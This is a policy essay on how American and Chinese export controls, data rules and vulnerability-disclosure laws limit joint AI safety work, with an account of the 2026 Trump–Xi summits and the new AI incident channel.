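The count shows that researchers in the two countries can work together for years on safety research that the rules don't cover. It doesn't show that export law is harmless. It covers published papers, which are outside the EAR, and excludes the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024, so it ends before BIS listed Zhipu and BAAI in early 2025.

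### The dispute over loosening the rules

One argument against loosening the rules is that safety knowledge also makes AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues accept this for some methods. They add that a good test of a dangerous ability could help a government trying to build a model with that ability, because it could use the scores to measure its progress. They suggest choosing the subject carefully, since they think evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models carries less of this risk than evaluating the models themselves.

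The EAR don't make this distinction, and they already allow most unpublished techniques for improving a model's performance to be shared with unlisted Chinese companies. Someone worried about capabilities might therefore oppose new exemptions and also want new controls on some safety research.

A second argument is that people would exploit an exemption. The Commerce Department's Inspector General has raised a similar concern about the exclusion for deemed exports. Once an American laboratory has sent a file to Beijing, neither the laboratory nor BIS can do much to control who reads it. BIS could limit the damage by restricting an exemption to listed kinds of information and requiring copies of what is sent, but those measures would only help BIS discover abuse after the fact.

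Those who want more cooperation reply that the controls create danger by discouraging contact between American and Chinese specialists. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue more broadly that an American race to build advanced AI would carry a high risk of war and of humans losing control of AI. They want countries to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous development together, which would be very hard without China.

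But Barnett and Scher's argument doesn't support loosening every control. Their research questions include how to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", and how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium. Someone who agreed with them could want American engineers to speak freely about safety failures and still want strict limits on chips.

Asia Times (2026) reports a different objection from Chinese commentators, who think more American curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. This is a reason to doubt the long-term value of chip controls, but the objection is weaker for safety information, since a company that developed its own safeguards because it couldn't get American ones would still have safeguards.

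The case for changing the rules is strongest for repairs to a listed developer's own model. Zhipu, for example, already has its model, so a repair for one dangerous failure would add little to the company's abilities, and the failure could harm people anywhere. The case is much weaker for general training methods, which Zhipu could use in everything it built afterwards. A blanket exemption for "AI safety" would cover both the repairs and the training methods.

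### Company secrecy, classification and politics

Loosening US export law would often achieve little, because something else would stop the same exchanges. The clearest evidence is that Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, which came two months after Commerce lifted its order on Anthropic's earlier models. If a close ally's testers can miss a model when no export order is known to apply, Chinese testers could hardly expect access just because BIS allowed it.

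The export rules generally allow Anthropic to send safeguard code to DeepSeek. But Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of extracting abilities from its models, and few companies would volunteer engineering help to a competitor they had accused of that.

Classification would block much of the work on weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private company produces it. If a model gave testers such information, a BIS licence wouldn't allow them to show it to a Chinese colleague. The joint agency could exchange general methods for testing models on nuclear topics, but probably not the models' answers.

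Congress can also obstruct cooperation through spending laws. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China without special authorisation. It could impose the same restriction on American officials in the joint agency, who would then be unable to take part in the work even if BIS had exempted it.

Export law matters most where a laboratory is willing to share and no other law prevents it. This could be true of advising Zhipu about a flaw that threatens people outside China, or of running joint tests with BAAI. It probably isn't true of chip layouts, because the companies that own them would keep them secret anyway.

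### China's own rules

China's own export controls resemble the American ones in important ways. Its Export Control Law covers technical data related to controlled items, as well as transfers from Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, so a Chinese engineer who explained controlled technology to an American in Vienna could be making an export. The Chinese government also keeps a separate list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added technology for personalised recommendations to that list.

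Data rules could cause more trouble for routine work. Chinese organisations must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, which includes data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Logs from a serious AI incident at a power company might qualify. A Chinese laboratory could probably send the secretariat a short description of the incident much sooner than the logs.

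Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, are even stricter. They forbid people to give unpublished information about a flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in an American company's software, the laboratory could tell that company but not the secretariat. The American exception for vulnerability disclosure also favours reports to those who will repair the flaw. The joint agency could work within both sets of rules by putting whoever finds a flaw in touch with the product's maker and keeping the technical details out of its own files.

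An American exemption would let information flow mainly from the United States to China unless China adopted a matching one, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept that. A treaty could require both countries to change their laws at the same time, a requirement that neither BIS nor the Entity List committee can impose.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Contacts on AI resumed under President Trump, partly through different officials. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reported that the two countries' trade negotiators were now mainly responsible for AI. It expected the talks to cover export controls and model governance.

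Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence".

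The governments left the details of the channel open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues had already proposed work in 2025 on a common definition of an AI incident and on rules for what information to share and with whom.

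Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat larger plan on 10 November. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to having each country test its own models and share what it learns. American officials could do most of it under the current rules.

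Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS's new rule on chips and remote computing took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both the guardrails agreement and the tighter chip controls. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

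Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention export rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. A president with that view would be unlikely to ask the Senate to approve a treaty creating the joint agency, whatever BIS would allow.

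The incident channel could still do some of the agency's work. Suppose an American laboratory finds that Zhipu's newest open-weight model will help almost anyone attack hospital networks. The laboratory can tell the US government, which can warn Beijing through the channel, and a Chinese ministry can tell Zhipu what the model does. The laboratory could also describe the failure to Zhipu directly. But it would probably need a licence to tell Zhipu about an unpublished way to repair the model, even if it sent the explanation through the two governments.
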